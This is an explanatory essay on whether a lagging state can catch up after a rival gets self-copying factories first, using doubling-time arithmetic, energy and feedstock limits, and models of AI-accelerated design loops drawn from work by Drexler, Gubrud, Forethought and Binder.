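# Can a lagging power catch up after a breakthrough in manufacturing?

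## The question and where it came from

General-purpose manufacturing is production technology that can make a very wide range of goods, including more of its own equipment. Nobody has it yet. Since the 1980s, writers on technology and strategy have asked what would happen if one state got it shortly before its rivals. In the simplest version, state A, the leader, switches on a factory that can build a copy of itself. Three months later, state B, the laggard, switches on the same kind of factory, with similar land, energy and engineers. The question is whether B ever catches up.

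The quick argument that B can't catch up is that A's factories have three months to build more factories, along with computers that help A's engineers design a better factory before B has finished its first. But B doesn't have to discover everything again. It knows that the technology works and may be able to copy how. If the technology has a ceiling, A will stop improving when it reaches it, while B is still improving. The answer depends on how fast each of these processes runs.

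### What a self-copying factory would be

The early debate centred on a proposed machine called the nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration is a loose group of researchers who hope to build one, and its paper *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a unit perhaps small enough for a desktop. The unit would take in electricity, cooling and a simple hydrocarbon such as propane, and produce finished objects of diamond and similarly stiff solids, with every atom in its intended place. This process is called molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing. Machines would hold reactive molecules in position and press them together, so the bonds that form would depend on where the molecules are placed rather than on chance collisions in a liquid.

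The factory could copy itself because it would consist of the same kinds of parts that it makes. A single molecular-scale fabricator can never make anything large, so Chris Phoenix, a researcher who worked on such designs in the 2000s, combined many of them with later stages that join small pieces into bigger ones. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Phoenix argued that the whole should be able to duplicate itself. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first set out the idea at length, had published an architecture of this kind in 1992. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, Drexler's design has ten stages of increasingly large machines and makes products of about a kilogram in a cycle of about an hour. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by a grant-making foundation, lists among Drexler's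 targets a production system that doubles its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. These figures are calculations about machines that do not exist, but a real factory could be hundreds of times slower and still pose the same problem for State B.

Computers would probably be among the early products. Processors suit a machine that places atoms exactly but at first makes little, because they are small, repeat a few kinds of part an enormous number of times, and are worth far more per gram than a girder. The Nanofactory Collaboration includes nanocomputers among the products of a first commercial factory, although its stated priority is medicine. Drexler's targets include computers that perform 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second for each watt. Somewhereville's *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025) describes a design for one component,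 a transistor of 7,694 atoms, by Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and Damian Allis. If those atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, a gram would hold about six billion billion such transistors, leaving out the wiring. A state that could make them in quantity would have much more computing power for designing whatever came next.

### From nanotechnology to AI-run industry

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a general audience. It centered on the assembler, a tiny mobile machine that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that the first state to have assemblers could quickly turn them into a decisive military force. He later shifted from mobile assemblers to fixed factories, which he considers better supported.

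Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for a talk, focused on the rivalry. At the time, the United States spent nearly as much on its military as the rest of the world combined, and its planners wrote as if its technological superiority could last indefinitely. Gubrud thought molecular manufacturing would end that superiority, because arsenals could grow so fast that a country one copying cycle behind would be outnumbered roughly two to one. Yet he doubted that anyone would get far ahead. Reaching the technology years before everyone else would cost a great deal, but the cost would fall steeply with each year of waiting, so a country that could not afford a crash programme might still get there soon after one that could. He thought the most likely outcome was that several powers would reach it at about the same time, each afraid of being slightly late.

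Gubrud's paper also contains the version of the question that people argue about now. He pointed out that any production system that runs without human labour can in principle reproduce itself, even if it works in ordinary bulk materials, though its copying cycle would be much longer.

In the 2000s the main institution studying the subject was the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small think tank in New York where Phoenix directed research. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Treder, 2005), the Center's announcement of a paper by Phoenix, divided development into three stages. In the first, computer-controlled machines build precise molecular structures. In the second, nanoscale tools build more tools. In the third, engineers combine the tiny products into large ones, which yields the desktop factory. Exponential growth starts in the second stage, so in a race between states a head start counts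 from then, and a laboratory success some years earlier may matter little. But Phoenix warned that early success could bring the later stages surprisingly quickly.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called what the leader could win a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined it as a superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition covers how large the advantage must be but not how long it lasts.

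*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, revived the old question without nanotechnology. In its scenario, AI systems do the thinking and robots do the physical work, so a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Forethought argues that this loop would make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. A country that started ahead might then come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much, and it takes seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop the copying. The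 main difference from Drexler's factory is speed. Forethought thinks that labour and infrastructure might eventually double in weeks, whereas Drexler's target was hours.

### How far the technology has got

No nanofactory exists, and specialists still dispute whether anyone could build one. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined Drexler's calculations in 2006. It identified no specific flaw but would not rely on them, because it saw no way to predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would reach, and it recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy, which summarises both verdicts, points out that the Royal Society discussed the matter in parts of two pages and seems to have had the older mobile assemblers in mind. Most of the people Open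 Philanthropy interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a well-funded effort with an agreed plan might develop it within a decade, while three other scientists expected it to take longer. One of the three, the physicist Richard Jones, had published a sceptical article in 2008. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of his points were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers".

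The most famous objection came from the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary for readers interested in cryonics, explains his objection that a mechanical tool would have "fat fingers", because it would need to control too many atoms at once, and "sticky fingers", because a fragment that sticks to the tool well enough to be carried may not come off where it is needed. Drexler answered that the tools would position bonded groups of atoms and would not need a finger for each atom.

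Experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, now bear directly on this dispute. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and forms an image from the tiny current between them, but the operator rarely knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement. Their probe ends in a broad, flat terrace of silicon, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the tips. Each molecule produces an image of the silicon and can react with it. With the voltage at zero, so that only mechanical movement drove the reaction, the team pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials.

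Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add material. Working at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, they placed pairs of carbon atoms on prepared sites and succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. They drew an X with nine pairs, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place. Building two of these chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying the rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a fault, which is impressive for chemistry but far too low for manufacturing. A part that took a million steps would need a failure rate below about one in 1.4 million to have even odds of coming out right, unless the machine could find and repair its own mistakes.

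Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on bare silicon their original molecule deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 tries and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 tries at 4 kelvin and in all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The team removed about ten atoms in sequence, and could use another operation to collect a loose atom left by an earlier one.

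Biostasis takes these results as substantial support for Drexler against Smalley, and this seems right on the narrow point that the tools can hold carbon and release it where the operator wants. A self-copying factory is much further off. The operations happen one at a time in an ultra-high vacuum, and each transfer changes the molecule that performs it. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four capabilities a factory needs: forming bonds mechanically, assembling the resulting parts under computer control, doing so on millions of lines in parallel, and designing the machinery. The Ottawa experiments concern the first, on silicon and not yet on diamond, and none of their tools has built another tool. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system to manipulate individual molecules. Such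 a system may eventually take over from the human operator.

The Nanofactory Collaboration says that in 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research organisation, published the first comprehensive experimental pathway to a working nanofactory. This appears to be *A Nanofactory Roadmap*, a research proposal for a full development programme. On their web page *Nanofactory Roadmap*, Freitas and Merkle date it "2008/2025", and they give similar double dates to two companion surveys of the instruments and single-atom tips that early work would need. They seem to have written the plan around 2008 and released it much later, so its release is little evidence of recent progress.

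Most of this work is public, which matters for whether a lagging power can catch up. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden jump in dangerous capability would surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a state ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. On present evidence, the slower kind of self-copying, which uses robots and AI in more or less ordinary factories, looks closer to being achieved.

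### Lead, gap and "permanent"

People who ask whether the laggard can catch up often confuse two measurements. The *lead* is the time by which the laggard trails, in months or years. The *gap* is the difference in capability or output at one moment, most naturally stated as a ratio. Forethought's example of ordinary growth shows that the lead can change while the gap stays the same. American output is about eight times British output, and if both economies double every 30 years, the ratio stays at eight. Eight is three doublings, so Britain trails by 90 years. If both economies began to double every year, the gap would still be eight, but the lead would shrink to three years.

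The reverse can happen too. In the table below, B starts with one factory three months after A did and then follows the same path, so A's lead stays at three months.

| How each state grows | A and B when B starts | A and B later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one factory a month | 4 and 1 | 103 and 100 | falls from 4 to 1.03 |
| Doubles every month | 8 and 1 | 1,024 and 128 | stays at 8 |
| Doubles every three months for half a year, then every month | 2 and 1 | 32 and 4 | rises from 2 to 8 |

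Forethought's growth equation is an extreme version of the last case. It makes output proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which output would become infinite. A bigger economy has an earlier *T*. If A's date is 12 months away and B's is 15, A's output is 15/12, or 1.25, times B's. Eleven months later it is four times B's, though B is still three months behind. The ratio rises without limit as A's date approaches. No real economy could follow such a curve to the end, but for as long as the curve holds, a constant lead in time produces a growing gap in output.

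But diffusion can shorten the lead by letting B skip work that A had to do. Diffusion is the flow of knowledge from leader to laggard through publication, trade, copying, hiring or spying. The gap also closes if A reaches a plateau and B can reach the same one, however late. A plateau is a period, or a final state, in which the leader's technology or output stops improving.

"Permanent" can therefore mean three things. The first is that the lead never closes, so B always passes each milestone three months after A. This may be harmless, as it is when A has 103 factories and B has 100. The second is that the gap, the ratio of A's factories to B's, never closes. That is worse for B if the ratio is eight, but hardly matters if it is 1.03. The third is that A uses its lead to prevent any rival from arising. In that case neither the lead nor the gap has to last, but the gap must be large enough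 for long enough for A to act. Gubrud thought that a state which won such a race would have "at most a few years" to decide. If A has already disarmed B, a plateau that would have let B draw level in factories no longer helps it.

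## How self-copying factories turn lost time into lost numbers

Give A and B identical factories, each of which builds one copy of itself in a time *d*. A starts with one factory and after a time *t* has 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> of them. B starts later by the lead, *L*, and so has 2<sup>(*t* − *L*)/*d*</sup>. Dividing A's number by B's gives the gap:

gap = 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

The date *t* has dropped out. Only the number of doublings that fit into the lead matters, and each of them multiplies the gap by two. For a lead of three months:

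| Doubling time | Doublings B misses | A's factories for each of B's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1/12 | 1.06 |
| 1 year | 1/4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 |
| 1 week | 13 | 8,192 |

As long as both sides keep doubling at the same pace, the ratio of A's factories to B's stays where it was on B's first day. A's surplus in factories still grows, but only in proportion to B's total. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio. Whether factories double in a year or in six months therefore hardly matters to B, but a doubling time of one week leaves A with 8,000 factories for each of B's, and half a week leaves it with 67 million.

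Gubrud claimed that each lost generation of replicators means a disadvantage of roughly two to one in forces, which is the same formula with *L* equal to *d*. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he supposed that a mature system might copy itself in fifteen minutes, and that the race would slow only when each side began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. At that speed, a three-month lead would let A finish growing long before B began, so the two-to-one figure applies to rivals who start within minutes of each other.

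The gap also applies to factories before it applies to weapons. A factory that can build its own mass in a week can use that week either to copy itself or to build at most its own mass in weapons. If A builds weapons for one week while B goes on copying, A falls from having 8,192 times as many factories as B to having 4,096 times as many. With monthly doubling, three months of building weapons while B copies would use up A's whole lead in factories, though A would then have the weapons.

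### How long a copy takes

A factory's copying time is its mass divided by the mass of new factory it builds per second. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, used this ratio to explain why size matters so much. His first example was a scanning probe microscope, the same type of instrument as the Ottawa microscopes, that weighs two kilograms and places ten carbon atoms a second. At that rate, it would need about 10<sup>25</sup> seconds to place its own weight in carbon, more than twenty million times the age of the universe.

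If the tool is made ten times smaller in every direction, its mass falls by a factor of 1,000. Its arm has a tenth of the distance to travel, so it makes ten times as many movements a second, and each movement still places one atom. The tool therefore produces its own mass about 10,000 times faster. Making it a million times smaller in every direction, to 100 nanometres, brings the time down to about ten seconds. Phoenix's own totals are ten times longer for both the original tool and the smallest one, so the speedup is the same. He thought that even 10,000 seconds would be good enough for a very worthwhile technology.

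The factor of 10,000 depends on the tool placing one atom at a time whatever its size, but in a whole factory, bigger machines handle bigger parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a design by Merkle in which four half-size cubes feed each cube. Adding one more stage multiplies the factory's mass by eight and its output by four, so the larger factory takes twice as long to produce its own mass. By this rule, a factory 1,000 times heavier takes only ten times as long to copy itself. A nanofactory is fast because it has an enormous number of tiny tools at its lowest level, and shrinking the whole factory adds comparatively little speed.

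In 1986, Drexler described a replicator made of a billion atoms that could handle a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. The first replicator alone could make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also replicated, there would be over 68 billion replicators by then. His later one-kilogram factory could in principle copy itself in an hour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a copying time of as little as twelve hours for Phoenix's tabletop design, which might weigh ten kilograms.

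As a check, the same book plots copying time against mass for 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines, and finds that the time rises with roughly the fourth root of the mass. A 100-ton lunar factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s, which would copy itself in a year, lies close to the line. For a one-kilogram replicator the line gives about seven months, so Drexler's factory would have to be some 5,000 times faster than an organism of its weight. That is not absurd, since a kilogram of bacteria can also double within an hour, but the bacteria remain separate cells, while the factory must assemble all its tiny products into one machine. The book suggests that nanotechnology could copy itself ten to a hundred times faster than organisms of equal size, which for a kilogram would mean a copy every two days to three weeks. The book's own assembler design appears to be at least a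 thousand times slower than biology. All the nanofactory times come from calculations.

### Robot factories

Measurements do at least exist for the machinery involved in self-copying with ordinary materials. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of AI-run industry into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Better work, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs might together raise output about tenfold. Nothing copies itself at this stage, so the leader can gain at most a tenfold advantage in output, which lasts only until B makes the same changes. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the robots, machine tools and factories can together build more of themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology.

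Forethought estimates the doubling time at the start of the second stage from figures for American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value had taken the form of new equipment, the capital would have doubled in about two years. This calculation leaves out wages, but Forethought expects that factories without people could more than make up for that by running day and night. Abundant AI management might then make the equipment two to four times as productive, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

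The other method starts from a single humanoid robot. Working round the clock at twice the average human's productivity, it might do $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000 to build, so it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, and a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks. After allowing for this, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of roughly a year. Forethought calls the note rough, and at one point it gives "a few years" instead.

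In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reached a similar figure with far more detailed data. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and tables of the equipment each industry holds. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything and machines did all the work. With the production methods of 2017, it would double roughly every year.

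Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. After accounting for the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays, it finds that output doubles in 1.2 years if factories run on wartime shifts, or about 2.2 years if people also consume a good part of the output. Factories designed without offices, driver's cabs and long-lived equipment might double in four to eight months using only existing technology. Across this whole range, a three-month lead gives A 8% to 70% more output than B. A lopsided result requires a longer lead. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles annually means four times the production.

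The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting its first method, Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and both rely on American accounts of capital. Both figures also apply to an economy already specialised in building more of itself. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double for the first time, because it makes many consumer goods and few robots.

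The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is more sceptical, guesses in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Counting from a single prototype, that is 27 to 30 doublings, or one every four to nine months. The early doublings would be easy because ordinary industry would build the robots, so this is not an estimate of how fast robots could copy themselves. It does suggest that the two sides disagree less about how fast growth would be than about when it would start.

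Forethought bases its estimate of the fastest possible growth on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it takes "days or weeks" as the shortest doubling time for machines capable of rebuilding an economy. If machines doubled every six weeks, a three-month lead would give the leader about 4.5 times as many as its rival. If they doubled every four days, it would have about seven million times as many. The analogy probably overstates how fast machines could multiply, since rats eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial system would have to produce its own inputs.

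Two sides with identical factories can still double at different rates if they reinvest different shares of their output. In one of Binder's examples, two countries of equal size could each grow at 80% a year, compounded continuously, by reinvesting everything. One does so and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. A laggard can also catch up this way. If A has twice B's output but reinvests only half of it, while B reinvests everything, B draws level in about 21 months.

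### From one kilogram to a billion tonnes

Suppose each state has room, materials and energy on its own territory for a billion tonnes of factory, and starts with one kilogram. A billion tonnes is 10<sup>12</sup> kilograms and 2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so growth takes just under forty doublings. With weekly doubling and a lead of 13 weeks, the race goes like this:

| Week | A | B | Gap |
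|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8.2 tonnes | 1 kilogram | 8,192 |
| 26 | 67,000 tonnes | 8.2 tonnes | 8,192 |
| 40 | 1 billion tonnes | 134,000 tonnes | 7,450 |
| 46 | 1 billion tonnes | 8.6 million tonnes | 116 |
| 50 | 1 billion tonnes | 137 million tonnes | 7.3 |
| 53 | 1 billion tonnes | 1 billion tonnes | 1 |

The ratio of A's mass to B's is highest from when B starts until A reaches the ceiling just before week 40. The gap in tonnes is widest when A reaches the ceiling, with a billion tonnes to B's 122,000. B then halves the ratio every week and reaches the ceiling just before week 53. Seven weeks before that, it still has less than 1% of A's mass, so B's government would have little to show for its efforts until almost the end.

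Faster copying makes the gap larger but shorter-lived. If factories doubled every hour, A would fill its territory in under two days. B, starting three months after A, would be behind by a trillion to one but would also catch up in under two days. In both cases, A has three months in which B has no self-copying factories. A can use that time to act against B or to improve its designs, which it can keep doing even when it has no room for more factories.

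In all these cases, B repeats A's history three months late, so the gap on any date equals the factor by which A grew in the previous three months. Anything that slows A's growth therefore narrows the gap.

### Energy, heat and raw material

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares the energy industry uses to make 123 materials with the thermodynamic minimum, which for most of them is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The last doubling in the example produces half a billion tonnes in one week. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, that would take about 17 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use. If the factories doubled every hour instead, they would already need that much power at three million tonnes. Their last doubling would take 2,800 terawatts, nearly half of what Binder's solar design could supply from all the land on Earth.

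This limit does not apply to the early doublings, because a small factory can draw on the existing grid. Doubling every week at 20 megajoules per kilogram takes 33 watts for each kilogram of factory. A state with 500 gigawatts to spare could continue at that rate until it had 15 million tonnes of factory, which is nearly 34 of the forty doublings. After that, it would have to build power supplies as fast as factories. Binder sketches a solar system for this, with panels of thin plastic film that last only a year. Including storage, power lines, transport and the factories that make it all, the system would take at least about ten days to a month to double. At those rates, a three-month lead would produce an advantage of between 550 to one and eight to one, so the energy limit would cut the gap well below 8,192 to one without closing it. Nanotechnology would face much the same limit if it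 had to store power overnight and send it across the country, although Binder cannot rule out doubling in several days if everything happened at one site.

The faster a factory copies itself, the harder it is to cool. If making a kilogram of factory releases 20 megajoules of heat, a factory that copies itself in a week gives off 33 watts per kilogram. One that copies itself in an hour gives off about 5.6 kilowatts per kilogram, as much as two or three electric kettles. Phoenix thought the problem significant but solvable. Drexler was more ambitious. Open Philanthropy lists among his targets the cooling of 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre, far more than a factory copying itself every hour would need. Heat seems more likely to slow a crude early design than to rule out fast copying.

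Raw material could matter sooner. Drexler's replicators sit in a special chemical bath and take what they need from it, and Gubrud expected early systems to need specialised feedstocks and controlled surroundings. Ordinary chemical plants would supply the feedstock, and their output does not double every week. Suppose each country can get only 1,000 tonnes of purified feedstock a week. A would reach that limit around week 20, with about 1,000 tonnes of factory, and could then add only 1,000 tonnes a week. When B reached the same point in week 33, A's factory mass would be 14 times B's, down from 8,192 times. A year later it would be 1.25 times B's.

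### Scarce parts and slow beginnings

A self-copying system can grow only as fast as its hardest-to-make part can be produced. For humanoid robots, this is currently the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world's output of reducers is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times the 2025 production of 16,000, or five doublings. They think a surge in demand could raise reducer output another ten- to thirtyfold within a few years, so the shortage would delay growth but probably not end it.

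Advanced chips are a harder case. In the discussion of Binder's first instalment, one reader suggested that they might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but said he had not looked into this in detail. A chip shortage might not show up in his tables, which lump many products together.

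Construction time also slows growth, and it slows faster factories more. Suppose a factory's output becomes working capacity only after a delay τ. If *k* is the growth rate without the delay, the actual rate *g* satisfies *g* = *k*e<sup>−*g*τ</sup>. Factories that would double every month without the delay double only every 3.4 months if their output takes six months to enter service. A's three-month lead then gives it an advantage of 1.8 to one instead of eight to one.

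The delay also differs between countries. Denain and Rivière give six to nine months for a new factory in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If a Western leader built from scratch, a Chinese rival could start three months later and still open its first robot factory a year earlier. Converting existing car plants, which takes six to ten months, would save the Western leader much of that time.

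The first self-copying machines are likely to be slow. If the first copy took three months, B would start with half as many machines as A, and could close that gap by working its machines harder or reinvesting more. It would have to do so early, because the gap widens once A's copying speeds up.

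## How better computers and faster design feed on each other

The factories in these examples copy themselves but never improve. A leader with a three-month head start would very likely improve the design. It would use its first factories to make computers, use the computers to design a better factory, and use that factory to make better computers. If each round takes less time than the last, the same three-month head start could give the leader a larger and larger advantage.

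### Once round the loop

If the leader's first factory can make processors, engineers can use the new computers to design the next factory, with programs that propose parts, simulate them, and keep or discard each one. Someone then has to build the chosen design, test it, and work out the causes of any failures.

The size of the part an engineer can simulate grows much more slowly than computing power. The usual quantum-mechanical calculation takes time that grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so a thousand times more computing lets an engineer simulate a part only about ten times as large in the same time. AI strengthens the feedback between computing and design because the same computers can also do designers' work, so adding computers also adds design capacity.

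Nobody can measure how fast this loop would run for a nanofactory, but the AI industry already runs a version of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the AI version into three loops with very different delays.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and other programs | About three months to train a new model, much less to refine a finished one |
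| Chip technology | Design better chips and better machines for making them | Weeks to start printing a new design, about a year to print as many chips as already exist |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory |

A leader that is three months ahead can therefore train about one more model than its rival. If the stock of chips doubles every year, the leader has about a fifth more chips. Each of its new chip factories opens only three months sooner.

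Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order of the table. Software work is easier to automate because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can watch their own staff do it. Chip engineers often learn from older colleagues, so AI has less to train on, and chip production needs advanced robots. The delays could also shrink as AI improves. In recent years "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, has doubled about every three months. Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that it could one day double daily. A three-month lead would then be worth ninety doublings instead of one, which is more than they think physics allows on Earth.

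If a nanofactory could make processors and copy itself in a week, chip production would take weeks instead of years. The slowest steps would then be training, design and testing.

### When a constant lead becomes a growing gap

Economists describe this kind of loop with a short equation. Let *A* be the level of the technology, for instance how much one factory can make in a month. (It has nothing to do with state A.) Then

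d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>1+*b*</sup>

Here *c* sets the overall pace and *b* determines how the pace changes as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *cA*<sup>*b*</sup>. If *b* is zero, this rate stays constant, as it does for factories that copy an unchanging design. If *b* is positive, the rate rises as the technology improves, so growth is superexponential. If *b* is negative, the technology still improves, but the rate falls.

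The right-hand side doesn't depend on the date, so a laggard with the same *b* and *c* passes through the same levels as the leader, at the same intervals. If it starts *L* months later, it stays *L* months behind, whatever *b* is. As with the factories, the gap in level is the factor by which the leader grew over the past *L* months, so it shrinks if *b* is below zero, stays the same if *b* is zero and widens if *b* is above zero.

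If *b* = 1, *c* = 1/24 per month, and the leader's technology starts at 1 in month 0, then after *t* months the leader is at 24/(24 − *t*) and a laggard three months behind is at 24/(27 − *t*). The leader's technology doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. In month 21 the leader is at 8 and the laggard at 4. Two months later the leader is at 24 and the laggard at 6.

The table gives the gap for this case and two others with the same starting pace and the same three-month lead.

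| Month | Gap if *b* = −½ | Gap if *b* = 0 | Gap if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.125 |
| 12 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 21 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 4 |

Setting *b* = 1 gives the curve in Forethought's growth equation, which here reaches infinity in month 24. If growth hit a ceiling before then, the laggard would reach the same level three months after the leader.

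Many people who expect AI to decide the contest between states assume the kind of growth shown in the right-hand column. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI does the research on AI, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". But the paper describes the progress as "exponentially compounding", and exponential growth belongs in the middle column, where the leader's advantage grows in absolute terms while the ratio stays at 1.13. For the ratio to grow, *b* has to be above zero and stay there long enough to matter.

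### Ideas get harder to find

Suppose the technology improves by 1%. Better tools make further research *p*% more productive, but the easiest improvements are now gone, which makes research *q*% less productive. The exponent *b* is *p* − *q*.

For a long period of economic history, *p* seems to have been the larger. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites estimates that the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the oldest figures are very uncertain. One explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in the leading economies responded to rising output by having fewer children. Output per person there has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year, even though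 the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more AI researchers.

For AI itself, economists estimate *r*, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the research that goes into it. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery, and each doubling of the technology supplies twice as many AI researchers, then *b* = 1 − 1/*r*. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of *r* = 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate gives *b* = 1/6, and the ends of the range give −1.5 and 0.7, so *b* could be positive or negative.

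The size of *b* matters as well as its sign. With *b* = 1/6 and the same starting pace as before, a three-month lead takes ten years to produce a twofold gap, compared with 21 months when *b* = 1. The gap then grows to 64-fold in less than two more years. A laggard on this path would see little change for most of a decade, so it would have time to respond to the lead but little reason to think a response was urgent.

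The evidence for acceleration is stronger for hardware. Each doubling of chip research has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which would make *b* about 0.8. That figure is too high, because the research included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. For robots that build robots, *b* is zero if twice as many robots build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in the robots raises it.

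Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the chance that each loop could speed up by itself if regulation and conflict do not interfere. They put it at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology, 80% for chip production and 90% for all three together. The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to keep accelerating. If it doesn't, the leader has to rely on the chip loops, where a cycle takes a year or more and three months is a small part of it.

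### Steps that computers cannot hurry

Even a strong feedback loop can stall if one step stays slow. Suppose a new factory takes twelve months to develop, nine for design and three for building and testing. Computers that make design ten times faster would cut the total to 3.9 months, but even instantaneous design would only cut it to three. As design time approaches zero, better computers barely shorten development, so *p* falls towards zero and *b* turns negative.

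*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for AI training. When the costs of two necessary processes add up and AI improves only one of them, progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls because the other has not improved. The same happens when a process is close to its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

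The speed of testing would depend on whether the tests can run side by side. To show that an operation fails less than once in a million tries, an engineer needs about three million tries in a row without a failure. One microscope making one attempt a minute would take almost six years, but a million tools working at that rate would take three minutes, so manufacturing can speed up its own testing by making more tools. Small moving parts also wear out fast enough to test quickly, since a part that moves a million times a second completes a billion cycles in 17 minutes. But nobody can learn how a coating survives twenty winters by exposing twenty samples for one winter each. Engineers can age a sample faster under harsher conditions, but they have to guess how well the harsh test matches real conditions.

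Debugging is often sequential too, because an engineer has to repair one fault before the next shows up. Current AI systems seem weakest at this kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI generally beats people who are given between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program, but solves few of the complex debugging problems in developers' tests. The first self-copying factory would presumably have a great many such problems.

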